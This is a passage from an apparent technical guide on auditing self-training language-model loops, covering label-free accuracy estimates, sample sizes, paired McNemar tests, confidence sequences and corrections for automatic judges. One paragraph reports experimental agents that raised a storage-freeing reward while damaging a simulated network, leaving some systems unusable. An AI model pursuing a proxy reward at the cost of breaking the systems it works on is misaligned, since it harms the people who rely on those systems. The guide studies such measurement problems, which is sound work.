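Disagreement between graders can also prove that something is wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* that two graders who disagree can't both be perfect, whereas complete agreement rules out nothing. In one test, GPT-4 and a group of researchers each compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 called 3 of them ties and the researchers called 10. From counts like these, Corrada-Emmanuel showed that at least one grader was right at most about 46% of the time on one type of verdict. GPT-4's actual accuracy on ties was about 14%.

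### Assumptions that would allow an estimate

Unlabelled data can reveal more about accuracy than this. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave finance questions to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in several altered forms. About 6% of the answers were wrong when the model was highly consistent across the forms, compared with 34% when it wasn't. Findings like this support the case in *Position* (2026) for training models to be self-consistent, which often requires no outside source of truth.

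However, almost 90% of all answers were highly consistent, so that group still contained 60% of the wrong ones. The relationship between consistency and accuracy can also reverse. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found in a medical case study that more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after controlling for benchmark performance. Using consistency to estimate accuracy therefore requires an assumption about how the two are related, and training a model on its own outputs can make that assumption false.

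One possible assumption is stable calibration, meaning that answers at a given confidence level are right as often as before. If answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and the same holds at every other confidence level, average confidence equals accuracy. Garg and colleagues' estimator, which counts the answers above a confidence threshold, relies on a similar kind of stability.

Self-training can change a model's confidence without changing its accuracy. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) trained a small model for five rounds on its own answers to 3,000 trivia questions, without selecting answers for agreement. Its accuracy barely changed, but its average confidence, which they had calibrated at the start, ended about 5 percentage points above its accuracy. Someone tracking only average confidence could have wrongly concluded that the model had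 improved.

Sumit and colleagues corrected most of this without labels by rescaling confidence each round until average entropy matched that of the calibrated starting model. But the correction worked because accuracy stayed flat. If accuracy had halved, the same rescaling would have restored roughly the original confidence and hidden the fall.

Another possible assumption is that two models make independent errors. On yes-or-no questions, two such models that are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of questions, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. Someone who knows only the 68% can calculate the 80% if the models are equally accurate and better than chance. With three models, they needn't be equally accurate. But if one model trains on the other's answers until they always agree, the same calculation gives 100%, even if both are still right only 80% of the time.

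Two checkpoints from one loop are especially unlikely to have independent errors, because one comes from training the other further. Even models from different companies share errors. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 items. Independent errors would have produced about 45 such items.

Knowing the type of shift would also make it possible to estimate accuracy. Under covariate shift, one can run the latest checkpoint on an old labelled set and give more weight to the kinds of question that have become more common. This works if the old set covers every kind of question in the new mix. A loop that writes its own questions can produce kinds that the old set lacks, and training on the old set's questions makes accuracy on them unrepresentative. The conditions for this method are most plausible when people write the questions and keep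 the labelled set out of training, but the method still needs some labels.

Under label shift, right and wrong answers each look as they did before, and only their proportions change. Sharpening breaks this assumption because it raises agreement on wrong majority answers until they look like right ones.

### Does outside feedback count as a label?

The two-worlds argument doesn't apply when the monitor also receives the result of running a program or acting in an environment, and that result differs between the worlds. Such a result is a ground-truth label for whatever it checks. The grader in Lin's programming runs supplied such labels. But if the model also writes the tests, a pass shows only that the program meets those tests, which may be wrong.

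Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, argue that a self-training loop needs a signal that comes from outside the model, results from the model's actions and is hard to manipulate, but that the signal needn't measure correctness. Their agents, based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote code to free up storage on a simulated computer network, and the loop kept only attempts that gained space. In separate tests, one series of agents gained about 5 gigabytes per run before training, 18 after one round and 26 after twelve.

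The amount of space gained is measured outside the model, so agreement among the model's answers couldn't inflate it. But it doesn't show whether an agent managed the network well, because agents could gain space while damaging the system. Any network they left too broken to use had to be replaced during the experiment.

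## How many fresh human labels an audit needs

In January 2010, the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) began reading the web continuously, and it was still doing so five years later, according to Mitchell (2015). It started with 10 to 15 examples of each kind of fact it was to collect, such as the names of cities or the teams that athletes play for. In each round it looked for more facts, accepted those that one component was very confident in or that several had proposed, and retrained itself on the enlarged collection. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge et al., 2010) reports that NELL accepted about 242,000 facts in its first 67 days. People intervened only briefly, to filter the inference rules it proposed.

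The facts NELL added became less accurate over its run, even though it kept adding a few thousand in every round. Several people judged 100 randomly chosen facts from each third of the run, and the share that was correct fell from 90% to 71% and then to 57%, although NELL's rules for accepting facts hadn't changed. Carlson and colleagues say this happened because the easiest facts came first and mistakes led to more mistakes. For example, NELL had listed "cookies" as a baked good. From web pages about browser cookies, it learned to treat the phrase "are enabled in" as a sign of a baked good, and it then accepted "persistent cookies" as one too.

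Three hundred judgments were enough to detect this decline because it was so large. Detecting a decline of a few points takes many more labels or a better design.

### What makes a sample fresh

An audit sample is *fresh* if the auditor draws it at random from the inputs that matter now, keeps it out of every training pool, and gives it to judges who don't know which checkpoint produced each answer.

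The audit sample has to be drawn at random from current inputs, which may differ from those at the start of training. If customers have begun asking about a new product, a sample of last year's questions will miss any damage to answers about it. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, warns against labelling items because their outcome already looked bad, for instance after a user complained. Such a sample contains too many errors, so the decision to label an item has to come before anyone knows how the answer turned out.

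The auditor has to keep the audit questions and any near copies out of training, not just the answers, because a self-training loop can train on a question without being given its answer. An audit set also becomes less useful each time its results influence the choice of a checkpoint, since later choices can overfit to it.

NELL's samples were drawn at random from facts it had already learned from. They were suitable for measuring the accuracy of the collection, but less so for measuring NELL's ability to read, because the later samples contained harder facts as well as the results of earlier mistakes. Running an early and a late version of NELL on the same unused web pages would have separated the effect of harder facts from the effect of earlier mistakes.

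### The margin of error of one audit

If a share *p* of *n* audited answers is right, the standard error of that share is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The range from 1.96 standard errors below *p* to 1.96 above it is a 95% confidence interval, meaning about 95% of ranges calculated this way contain the true accuracy. At 80% accuracy, 100 labels give a margin of about ±8 points and 400 labels about ±4. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

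This formula assumes that the questions are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the true standard error was three times the simple one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. DROP was therefore about as informative as a test with a ninth as many independent questions. If an auditor picks 20 documents and asks 20 questions about each, the 400 labels may provide far less evidence than labels for 400 independent questions would.

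Sampling several answers to each question makes an audit somewhat more precise without requiring more human labels. Once a judge has established the right answer, a program can score any number of short answers against it. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Scoring four answers per question instead of one then halves the variance, as doubling the number of questions would. In this example, repeated answers can't reduce the variance by more than two-thirds, because the variance from the choice of questions remains.

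The simple formula is unreliable for small samples and for accuracies near 0% or 100%. If all 20 answers in an audit are right, it gives a margin of error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using intervals of this kind for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items, and finds that Bayesian intervals and better-suited classical methods are much more reliable.

When an audit finds no errors, the *rule of three* gives an upper limit on the true error rate. If that rate is *e*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* answers is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, or roughly exp(−*en*). This chance drops to 5% when *en* is about 3, so with 95% confidence the error rate is at most about 3/*n*. With 100 error-free answers, the limit is about 3%. Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 error-free answers.

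Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked. If judges notice only 80% of errors, the limit rises from 3/*n* to about 3.75/*n*. This matters for a self-training loop because the errors that remain after training may be mostly plausible ones, which judges are more likely to miss.

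### Testing for a fall with separate samples

An auditor usually wants to know whether accuracy has fallen since an earlier checkpoint. The simplest method is to draw a separate sample for each checkpoint and compare the two accuracies. The number of items needed depends on how much risk the auditor accepts of a false alarm when nothing has changed and of missing a real decline. Auditors often limit the false-alarm risk to 5%. The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a decline of a stated size, and 80% is a common target.

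For a test that looks only for declines, from accuracy *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of items per checkpoint is about

(1.645 + 0.842)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.842 from the 80% power. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 860 items for each checkpoint, or 1,720 in all. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, can calculate the sample size for a chosen power or the power of an existing sample.

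### Testing both checkpoints on the same questions

Much of the noise in that comparison comes from one sample happening to contain harder questions than the other. Giving both checkpoints the same questions removes that noise. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) developed this *paired* design for detecting damage to language models in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, based on Quinn McNemar's 1947 test.

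The difference in accuracy between the two checkpoints comes entirely from *flips*, the questions whose score changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If accuracy hasn't changed, a flip is equally likely to go either way. *McNemar's test* checks whether there are more right-to-wrong flips than those even odds would plausibly produce.

Take an audit of 250 questions with these results:

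| | New checkpoint right | New checkpoint wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old checkpoint right** | 180 | 20 |
| **Old checkpoint wrong** | 8 | 42 |

Accuracy fell from 80% to 75.2%, and 20 of the 28 flips were losses. The probability of getting at least 20 heads in 28 fair coin tosses is about 0.018, so this is fairly good evidence of a decline. The same accuracies from two separate samples of 250 would give a probability of about 0.10, which most auditors would not treat as a detection. Even in the paired audit, the 95% interval for the size of the fall is wide, from about 1 to 9 points.

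If a share *f* of the questions flip and accuracy falls by δ, the required number of questions is about

(1.645 + 0.842)² · *f* / δ².

The more answers flip between right and wrong, the more questions an audit needs to detect the same fall in accuracy, because gains and losses that cancel out only add noise. The table compares the designs for a model that starts at 80% accuracy.

| Fall in accuracy | Separate samples, items per checkpoint | Same questions, 10% flips | Same questions, 20% flips |
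|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 860 | 250 | 490 |
| 2 points | 5,130 | 1,550 | 3,090 |
| 1 point | 20,150 | 6,180 | 12,370 |

The formula slightly underestimates how many labels a small audit needs. With 250 questions and a 10% flip rate, there are only about 25 flips to analyse, and the exact test has a little under 80% power. Auditors also have to guess the flip rate in advance, although a pilot sample helps.

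Pairing also helps when the models are unrelated. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that the standard formula for separate samples typically required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test. Kotawala also showed that it is easy to miscalculate the paired sample size. Some common calculators give the size for separate samples, which a user might multiply by one minus the correlation between the two models' scores. In one example, this gives 515 questions when the right number is 1,028. An audit with 515 questions would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference it was meant to find.

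### What the test found in compressed models

Kübler and colleagues tried the test on models compressed by storing numbers with fewer bits. They scored each version of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks.

Two of the compressed versions had similar numbers of flips, but only one showed signs of damage. In the first, 1,095 answers changed from right to wrong and 1,106 from wrong to right. The other used fewer bits for the stored intermediate results that a model reuses while writing. It had 1,241 losses and 1,042 gains, a fall of 0.8 points that would happen by chance about twice in 100,000 tries. The number of flips alone therefore doesn't show whether a model got worse, especially since rerunning the original model flipped 1.3% of the scores.

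The test didn't flag any of four versions whose changes should have been harmless, such as running the model on different hardware. This supports the method, but the benchmarks had answer keys, so the labels were free. At the same flip rate, an audit would need about 9,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting that 0.8-point fall. Few organisations would pay people to judge that many, so human audits are realistic mainly for detecting declines of several points.

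Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping questions whose answers are unlikely to flip. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness on a benchmark of about 12,000 questions and removed those it always got right or always got wrong. This cut the benchmark almost in half and kept 86% to 89% of the flips in two compressed versions of the model. Dropping questions is riskier when auditing a self-training loop. Compression changes a model slightly, so it tends to flip answers that were already unstable. Long self-training can change the model much more, and if the model began to fail questions it used to always get right, the audit would miss those failures because the questions had been removed.

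### Judging only the answers that differ

When answers are short enough to compare automatically, the auditor needs judgments only on the questions where the two checkpoints give different answers. If both answer 46, they are either both right or both wrong, so the question can't be a flip. If the checkpoints differ on 15% of 250 questions, the audit takes about 38 judgments instead of 250. For difficult problems that take an expert an hour each to check, this cuts the work from about six weeks to one.

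Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, used this idea in a system that tests each new version of a model before its release. When versions differed on at most 10% of predictions, the system needed 2,188 labels to measure a change in accuracy to within one percentage point. It needed far more than 38 because they wanted the result to be reliable 99.99% of the time. Labeling that many examples for a simple task, at five seconds each, still takes only about three hours.

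Balachandran proved that this strategy is close to the best possible. If two models disagree on a share ρ of inputs, an auditor who can see where they disagree needs only about ρ times as many labels as one who can't. In tests with a tolerance of one point, harmless updates that changed more than 1% of answers took a median of 327 labels to approve, compared with 2,906 when the auditor labelled inputs at random. Most of these updates were small changes to classifiers. The saving would be smaller for a self-training loop that changes many answers in each round.

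An audit sometimes needs no labels. Two checkpoints that give the same answer on 99% of inputs can't differ in accuracy by more than one point. If they agree on all of 300 fresh questions, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that their accuracy differs by no more than about a point. This doesn't contradict the two-worlds argument, because accuracy itself could still be anything. Comparing with the starting model also matters, because ten rounds that each change 1% of answers could add up to a 10-point fall.

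Using one verdict for identical answers also reduces the harm from judges' mistakes. Suppose judges get 10% of their verdicts wrong at random. If they assess the two checkpoints separately, identical answers sometimes receive different verdicts, which creates false flips. Detecting a 5-point fall then takes about 940 questions, compared with 250 if judges made no mistakes. With a shared verdict for identical answers, it takes about 350.

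Judging only the differing answers does not measure the model's absolute accuracy. The 38 judgments can show that the new checkpoint is five points worse, but not whether the old one was at 80% or 40%, because nobody has checked the 212 answers that both checkpoints share. In a self-training loop, these may include errors that the model made from the start and that training has only made it more confident in. Judging a random 60 of the shared answers as well would give the absolute accuracy to within about 8 points, for a total of 98 judgments.

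This shortcut is valid only if the final answer is all that matters. If the reasoning matters too, two solutions that end in 46 can differ in quality, and both need a judge.

### Damage that an average hides

A falling average can make a model look worse at everything when it has got worse at only a few subjects. Carlson and colleagues checked 14 randomly chosen kinds of fact separately, with 25 examples of each per period. In the last third of the run, nine of the 14 were still more than 90% correct, but accuracy on card game names had fallen from 40% to 20% and then to zero. Casino spam on the web had led NELL to accept strings such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list", and it was now accepting card game names more than four times as fast as before.

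Weighted by the number of facts NELL accepted in each category, accuracy across the 14 categories fell from about 92% in the first third to 59% in the last, close to the overall figures of 90% and 57%. Without card games, it fell only from about 95% to 89%. Samples of 25 are small, but much of NELL's decline may well have come from a few categories that got much worse.

Damage to a small group of questions can also barely change the average. If accuracy on 5% of questions falls from 80% to 40% and accuracy on the rest stays the same, the average falls by two points. If 10% of all answers flip, a paired audit of the whole population needs about 1,550 questions to detect this drop. An audit of the affected group alone could detect the damage with about 25 questions, even if half of the group's answers flipped.

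A *stratified* audit divides the inputs into groups and draws a set number from each, with extra items from groups that are rare or where errors are costly. The auditor then has to weight each group by its real share of the inputs to get the overall accuracy. With 200 questions from the damaged 5% and 200 from the rest, the raw average would be 60%, but the true average is 78%. For serious errors, the rule of three applies to each group separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug side effects in particular age groups. In an audit of a medical assistant, 300 faultless answers about dosage would put an upper limit of about 1% on the error rate for dosage, but 300 faultless answers spread over all subjects would provide little information about dosage.

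Testing more groups raises the chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed, ten tests with a 5% false-alarm rate have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Lowering the rate to 0.5% for each group solves this but nearly doubles the number of items each group needs.

Kübler and colleagues offer an alternative, the *max drop test*, which measures how far the losses in each group exceed half of the flips, relative to the expected noise, and takes the largest value. It then simulates fair coin tosses for all groups many times and counts how often the largest simulated value is at least as high. One compressed model had 577 losses and 549 gains in total, which looked harmless, but on the science benchmark GPQA it had 17 losses and only 4 gains. Under the test, the probability of a result this extreme occurring by chance in any of the six benchmarks was 1.4%. This suggests real damage, but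 Kübler and colleagues tested 17 model versions, so one such result could be luck. In their simulations, the max drop test worked best when only one task was damaged, and pooling all flips worked best when the damage was spread evenly.

Balachandran tested each group separately and divided the permitted false-alarm rate among them. In 72 audits with eight groups each, this method found 89% of the deliberately damaged groups and wrongly flagged only three undamaged groups. But the auditor had defined the groups in advance, and damage that cuts across them could go unnoticed.

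An audit of a self-training loop could sensibly group questions by the starting model's agreement rate, which can be measured without labels. In the earlier example of 100 questions under sharpening, the 40 questions with a wrong majority had lower starting agreement, and the rising average hid their losses. Real questions wouldn't separate so neatly, but sampling extra questions with low starting agreement would make such losses easier to find.

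### Outputs without a single right answer

Essays, summaries and advice have no single right answer, so a judge often sees the old and new checkpoints' responses to the same prompt in random order and picks the better one. The auditor can then ignore ties and apply McNemar's test with preferences in place of flips. If the old checkpoint wins 60% of the untied pairs, the auditor needs about 155 of them to detect the difference. If it wins 55%, the auditor needs about 620.

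Almost every pair of open-ended outputs differs, so every pair needs a judgment, and the audit can't save labels as it does with short answers. Balachandran's guarantees don't cover this case because they require a score that depends only on the model's answer and the correct label, not on a judge's verdict. A preference also shows only which response is better, when both could be acceptable or both could contain the same false claim.

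With a limited budget, it's usually better to judge more pairs than to collect several opinions on each. *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (2021) compared ways of assigning judges and found that assigning one randomly chosen judge to each pair required the fewest judgments to identify the better system, whether the difference between systems was large or small. Extra opinions reduce the noise from individual judges but provide no information about other prompts. They also don't correct a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for confident writing.

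Judges can also give scores, which distinguish a slight decline from a serious one. Kübler and colleagues analyse scores with a *permutation test*, which randomly swaps the two models' scores on each item, repeats this many times, and counts how often the average fall is at least as large as the observed one. They applied it to a compressed model's answers to factual questions, which a program had scored by their overlap with the correct answers. The test gave a p-value of 0.0014, compared with 0.047 when they first reduced each score to a pass or a fail. Human ratings would work the same way, so an auditor who already has detailed scores shouldn't reduce them to right and wrong.

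## Auditing round after round on a small label budget

When a team audits every round of a loop with fresh questions, each audit adds another chance of a false alarm, just as each test does when a team tests many groups. If the team divides the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm among ten rounds, each audit requires about 1.9 times as many labels. The paired audit that could detect a 5-point fall with 250 questions then requires about 470, or 4,700 over the ten rounds.

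### Sharing out the false alarms

Dividing by ten works only if the team knows in advance that there will be ten rounds. For a loop with no planned end, *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving audit number *k* a false-alarm rate of δ/(*k*(*k* + 1)), where δ is the rate for the whole run. If δ is 5%, the first audit gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%, and the shares never add up to more than 5%. The number of labels needed per audit grows slowly, with the tenth audit taking about 2.8 times as many as a one-off audit and the hundredth about 4.5 times. An abandoned audit still uses up its share, because otherwise the team could keep restarting until it got the result it wanted.

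A test for decline accepts a new checkpoint unless the evidence shows that it is worse, so declines too small to detect get through and can add up over many rounds. In research on medical prediction models, this problem is known as *bio-creep*. Wu and colleagues instead keep the old model unless fresh data show that the new one is better. This limits bio-creep, but with few labels it also rejects many real improvements. The fresh data are essential. In 76.5% of runs in an experiment on settings for numerical integration, a rule that adopted any change that looked better on eight test problems adopted at least one that brought no improvement.

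A team with few labels may do better to audit less often. Suppose it has 2,500 labels for ten rounds, 10% of scores flip, and the total false-alarm rate is 5%. If accuracy falls by 2 points in the first round and stays there, ten audits of 250 questions have about a 45% chance of detecting the fall. Two audits of 1,250 questions, after rounds five and ten, have about an 85% chance. For a 5-point fall, frequent audits are better. Each small audit has almost an even chance of detecting it, so the team would probably know within two rounds instead of waiting until round five.

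### Stopping an audit early

If a checkpoint is clearly worse, the auditor will want to stop labelling as soon as the evidence is good enough. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't allow this, because its guarantee holds only for a sample size chosen in advance. An auditor who recalculates the interval after each label and stops once it shows a decline will raise false alarms more than 5% of the time, and with enough labels would eventually raise one about a model that hasn't changed.

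A *confidence sequence* avoids this problem. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) describes it as a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The auditor can therefore check the interval after every label and stop at any point.

Most confidence sequences rely on a betting argument. Suppose an auditor starts with one dollar and, at each flip between two checkpoints, bets 40% of the current sum that the flip is a loss (right to wrong). A loss multiplies the sum by 1.4, and a gain (wrong to right) multiplies it by 0.6. If the checkpoints are equally accurate, the bets are fair, and *Ville's inequality* limits the chance that the sum ever reaches 20 dollars to 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore report a decline as soon as the sum reaches that amount.

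In the earlier audit with 20 losses and 8 gains, the sum ends at about 14 dollars. Unless it passed 20 dollars along the way, the auditor has to continue, even though a single test at the end gave a probability of 0.018. If later flips came in the same proportions, the sum would reach 20 dollars after about 32 flips, or some 285 questions. This is a favourable case because the 40% stake happens to be close to the best one for a decline of this size. Nobody knows the best stake in advance, so Wu and colleagues split the money equally over stakes of 10%, 25%, 50% and 75%. With that split, the sum in this audit would end at only about 6 dollars.

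To get an interval for accuracy, the auditor runs such bets against every possible value and keeps the values against which the bets haven't paid off. For large samples, this approach is known as *time-uniform central limit theory*. It averages over bets of all sizes, and *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) derives the resulting intervals. They are wider than ordinary intervals, by a ratio that grows very slowly in the long run. *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (2026) gives a sequence whose half-width approaches σ√(2 log log *n*/*n*), where σ is the standard deviation of a single score, compared with 1.96σ/√*n* for an ordinary interval. At realistic sample sizes, the extra width is still substantial.

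An auditor with a limited number of labels doesn't need a guarantee that holds indefinitely. Mathis and Waudby-Smith derive narrower intervals that hold only up to a chosen maximum sample size. These are continuous versions of two older designs with a fixed number of looks. Pocock's design is equally strict at every look, while O'Brien and Fleming's is very strict at first and close to an ordinary test at the end. The table compares the options for a model with 80% accuracy.

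| When the auditor may look | Margin at 400 labels | Labels needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|
| Once | ±3.9 points | 1 |
| Ten planned looks, O'Brien–Fleming | ±4.2 points at the last look | 1.1 times |
| Ten planned looks, Pocock | ±5.1 points | 1.7 times |
| Ten planned looks, error rate divided by ten | ±5.6 points | 2.1 times |
| After any label, with a sequence tuned for 400 | ±6.1 points | 2.4 times |

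Splitting the allowed error rate across looks is wasteful here because successive looks use mostly the same data. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) adds that each look's portion approaches zero as looks accumulate, so the auditor can no longer control how often declines are missed.

The auditor still has to divide the allowance for false alarms among rounds, because each checkpoint has its own accuracy and needs a new sequence. A single sequence across all rounds can be valid, but only for the average accuracy so far. If accuracy is 80% for five rounds and 70% for the next five, with the same number of labels in each round, that average ends at 75% and shows only half of the decline.

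### Correcting an automatic judge

An automatic judge, usually another language model, can score thousands of answers cheaply but may be biased. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how a small human-labelled sample can remove the bias. Suppose a judge scores 10,000 of a checkpoint's answers and accepts 85%. People then check another 400 answers, drawn at random, which the judge also scores. The judge wrongly accepts 28 of these and wrongly rejects 12, so its acceptance rate is too high by (28 − 12) / 400, or 4 percentage points. The corrected estimate of accuracy is 81%.

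If the judge scores *N* answers and people label *n* others, the variance of the corrected estimate is

Var(judge)/*N* + Var(judge − human)/*n*.

With thousands of automatic scores, the first term is close to zero. The second depends on how often the judge and the humans disagree. If they agree on 90% of answers and the judge's mistakes are balanced, Var(judge − human) is 0.10. When the model is 80% accurate, the variance of the human verdicts is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the judge reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 1.6. But if the judge and the humans agree on only 80% of answers, Var(judge − human) is 0.20, and the auditor would need 25% more labels than without the judge.

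*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this by giving the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. In the example, this raises the saving at 90% agreement from a factor of 1.6 to 1.9. At 80% agreement, it turns the loss into a saving by a factor of about 1.2.

The auditor has to estimate the correction again in every round. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. At 80% accuracy, it accepts 81% of all answers. Then suppose accuracy falls to 70% and the wrong answers become more plausible, so the judge accepts 48% of them. It still accepts 81% of all answers, and an auditor using the old correction would see no decline. Errors that the judge and the model share could produce this pattern.

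### Why a judge rarely saves more than half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on these savings. If the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of randomly sampled human labels needed by more than half, however many automatic scores it uses.

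A high agreement rate doesn't show that a judge is useful. Suppose that 5% of a model's answers are wrong and that 5% of the judge's verdicts are too. At best, the judge rejects every wrong answer and all its mistakes are rejections of right answers, so only half of its rejections are correct. The best possible correction would then reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of 1.9. At worst, the judge accepts everything. It is still right 95% of the time, but it doesn't reduce that number.

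In experiments with the multiple-choice test MMLU, judges reduced the number of labels needed by more than a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering, or when the judge is better than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, for example, the limit rises to a factor of four. A team training a small model may well have such a judge, but one training the strongest model available probably doesn't.

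Without a correction, a judge weaker than the model could make a working self-training loop look as if it were degrading. Suppose the judge's own answers serve as the answer key, and each new checkpoint correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some others. Every time the model corrects an error that it shared with the judge, its score drops. Dorner and colleagues showed this effect by using GPT-4's answers to rank Claude against artificially improved versions of Claude.

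Choi, Kuai and colleagues report much worse results for newer models in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026). They used human labels to estimate how often a judge accepts right and wrong answers, then calculated accuracy from those two rates and the judge's overall acceptance rate. Eight models judged one another on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Using the judge would have saved human labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5, yet using those verdicts would take four times as many human labels as relying on human labels alone. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, no pair would have saved any labels.

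This comparison understates how useful the judges are, because the method uses human labels only to measure the judge and discards their direct evidence about the model's accuracy. The judge with 90% agreement in the example above would narrowly fail this test, even though the tuned correction saves a factor of 1.9 with it. But Choi and colleagues point out that with few labels, choosing the judge's weight in the tuned correction adds considerable error of its own.

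### Choosing which answers to check

A model's stated confidence can help an auditor choose a sample even when that confidence is poorly calibrated. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro by confidence and sampled from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error in estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Taking equal numbers from each group raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers fell into a few groups. Sharpening would probably shrink the gain, since confidence does little to separate answers when the model is confident about all of them.

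In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) choose items for human labeling one at a time. Several automatic judges score each item, and a model trained on earlier human labels predicts how uncertain the human verdict is. More uncertain items are more likely to go to a human, but every item has some chance. To remove the bias from this uneven selection, each label is weighted by one divided by its item's chance of selection, so an item with a 10% chance counts ten times. The auditor stops when a confidence sequence becomes narrow enough.

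A test of the method on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, estimated how often a DeepSeek model agreed with those choices. The method needed about 870 labels to reach an interval with a total width of 0.10, compared with 1,100 for the best competing method. But at an agreement rate of about 62%, an auditor who fixed the sample size in advance would need only about 360 labels for that width, without using any judges. Being able to stop at any time therefore added more labels than the method's selection saved. The method makes most sense when the auditor can't settle on a sample size beforehand.

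How the auditor measures uncertainty also matters. In simulations, sending people the items on which the judges disagreed most was much worse than choosing items at random. The amount of disagreement among judges may not reflect how predictable the human verdict is.

The method assumes that the items and their correct verdicts come from a fixed distribution. A model that changes during the audit breaks this assumption, so an auditor has to freeze each checkpoint and treat its round separately. The auditor can reuse what the selection rule learned in earlier rounds, as long as the new items are fresh. If the rule is out of date, the audit needs more labels but remains valid.

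### Auditors' own mistakes

Human auditors are imperfect too. Their *sensitivity* is the share of right answers that they accept, and their *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that they reject. If they accept a share *r* of all answers, the model's accuracy is

(*r* + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose sensitivity is 95% and specificity is 80%. When accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, the share that the auditors accept falls from 80% to 72.5%, only three-quarters of the true decline. The formula converts 72.5% back to 70%. An auditor who only wants to know whether accuracy fell can skip the correction if sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, but the smaller apparent fall takes more labels to detect.

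The correction also adds uncertainty because it relies on estimates of the auditors' error rates. If experts re-examine 100 right and 100 wrong answers to estimate those rates, Choi and colleagues' formula gives an audit of 400 answers at 70% accuracy a margin of about ±8 points instead of ±4. Even with unlimited audit labels, the margin would stay at about ±5 points. The experts should re-examine answers from the current round, because the auditors' error rates can change as the model does. If the auditors' reliability is unknown, one verdict per answer isn't enough to determine accuracy.

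### Wearing out an audit set

Reusing labelled questions to choose between checkpoints makes the scores misleading. Suppose a team scores ten equally good checkpoints on the same 250 questions and keeps the one with the highest score. If any two checkpoints' scores differ on 10% of the questions, luck alone will make the winner's score about 2 points too high on average, enough to hide a real 2-point decline.

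Wu and colleagues separate choosing a checkpoint from testing it. A team can use a development set as often as it likes to choose a checkpoint, but must then freeze the checkpoint and test it on fresh data. The fresh data can be new random draws from a fixed pool, even if some items have been drawn before. But these draws measure accuracy only on the pool, so the team can't use them to tell whether the model has become better at those questions than at others.

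An auditor can also reuse a test set by revealing less about each result. The release-testing system of Renggli and colleagues can do this by telling developers only whether each version passed. Ten pass-or-fail results can lead to only about 1,000 different situations in which the auditor runs a test, so dividing the 5% false-alarm rate by 1,000 accounts for all of them. The reused test set needs about 3.6 times as many questions as a one-off audit, or some 900 in the paired example, compared with 4,700 fresh ones.

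## Separating real losses from measurement noise

Training doesn't cause all the flips in a paired audit, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If an unchanged model loses 9 questions out of 200 between two runs, then 9 losses after a round of self-training are no evidence of damage. The auditor can measure this noise with a *frozen control*, a copy of the starting model that gets no self-training. The auditor runs the copy through the same evaluation and counts the flips.

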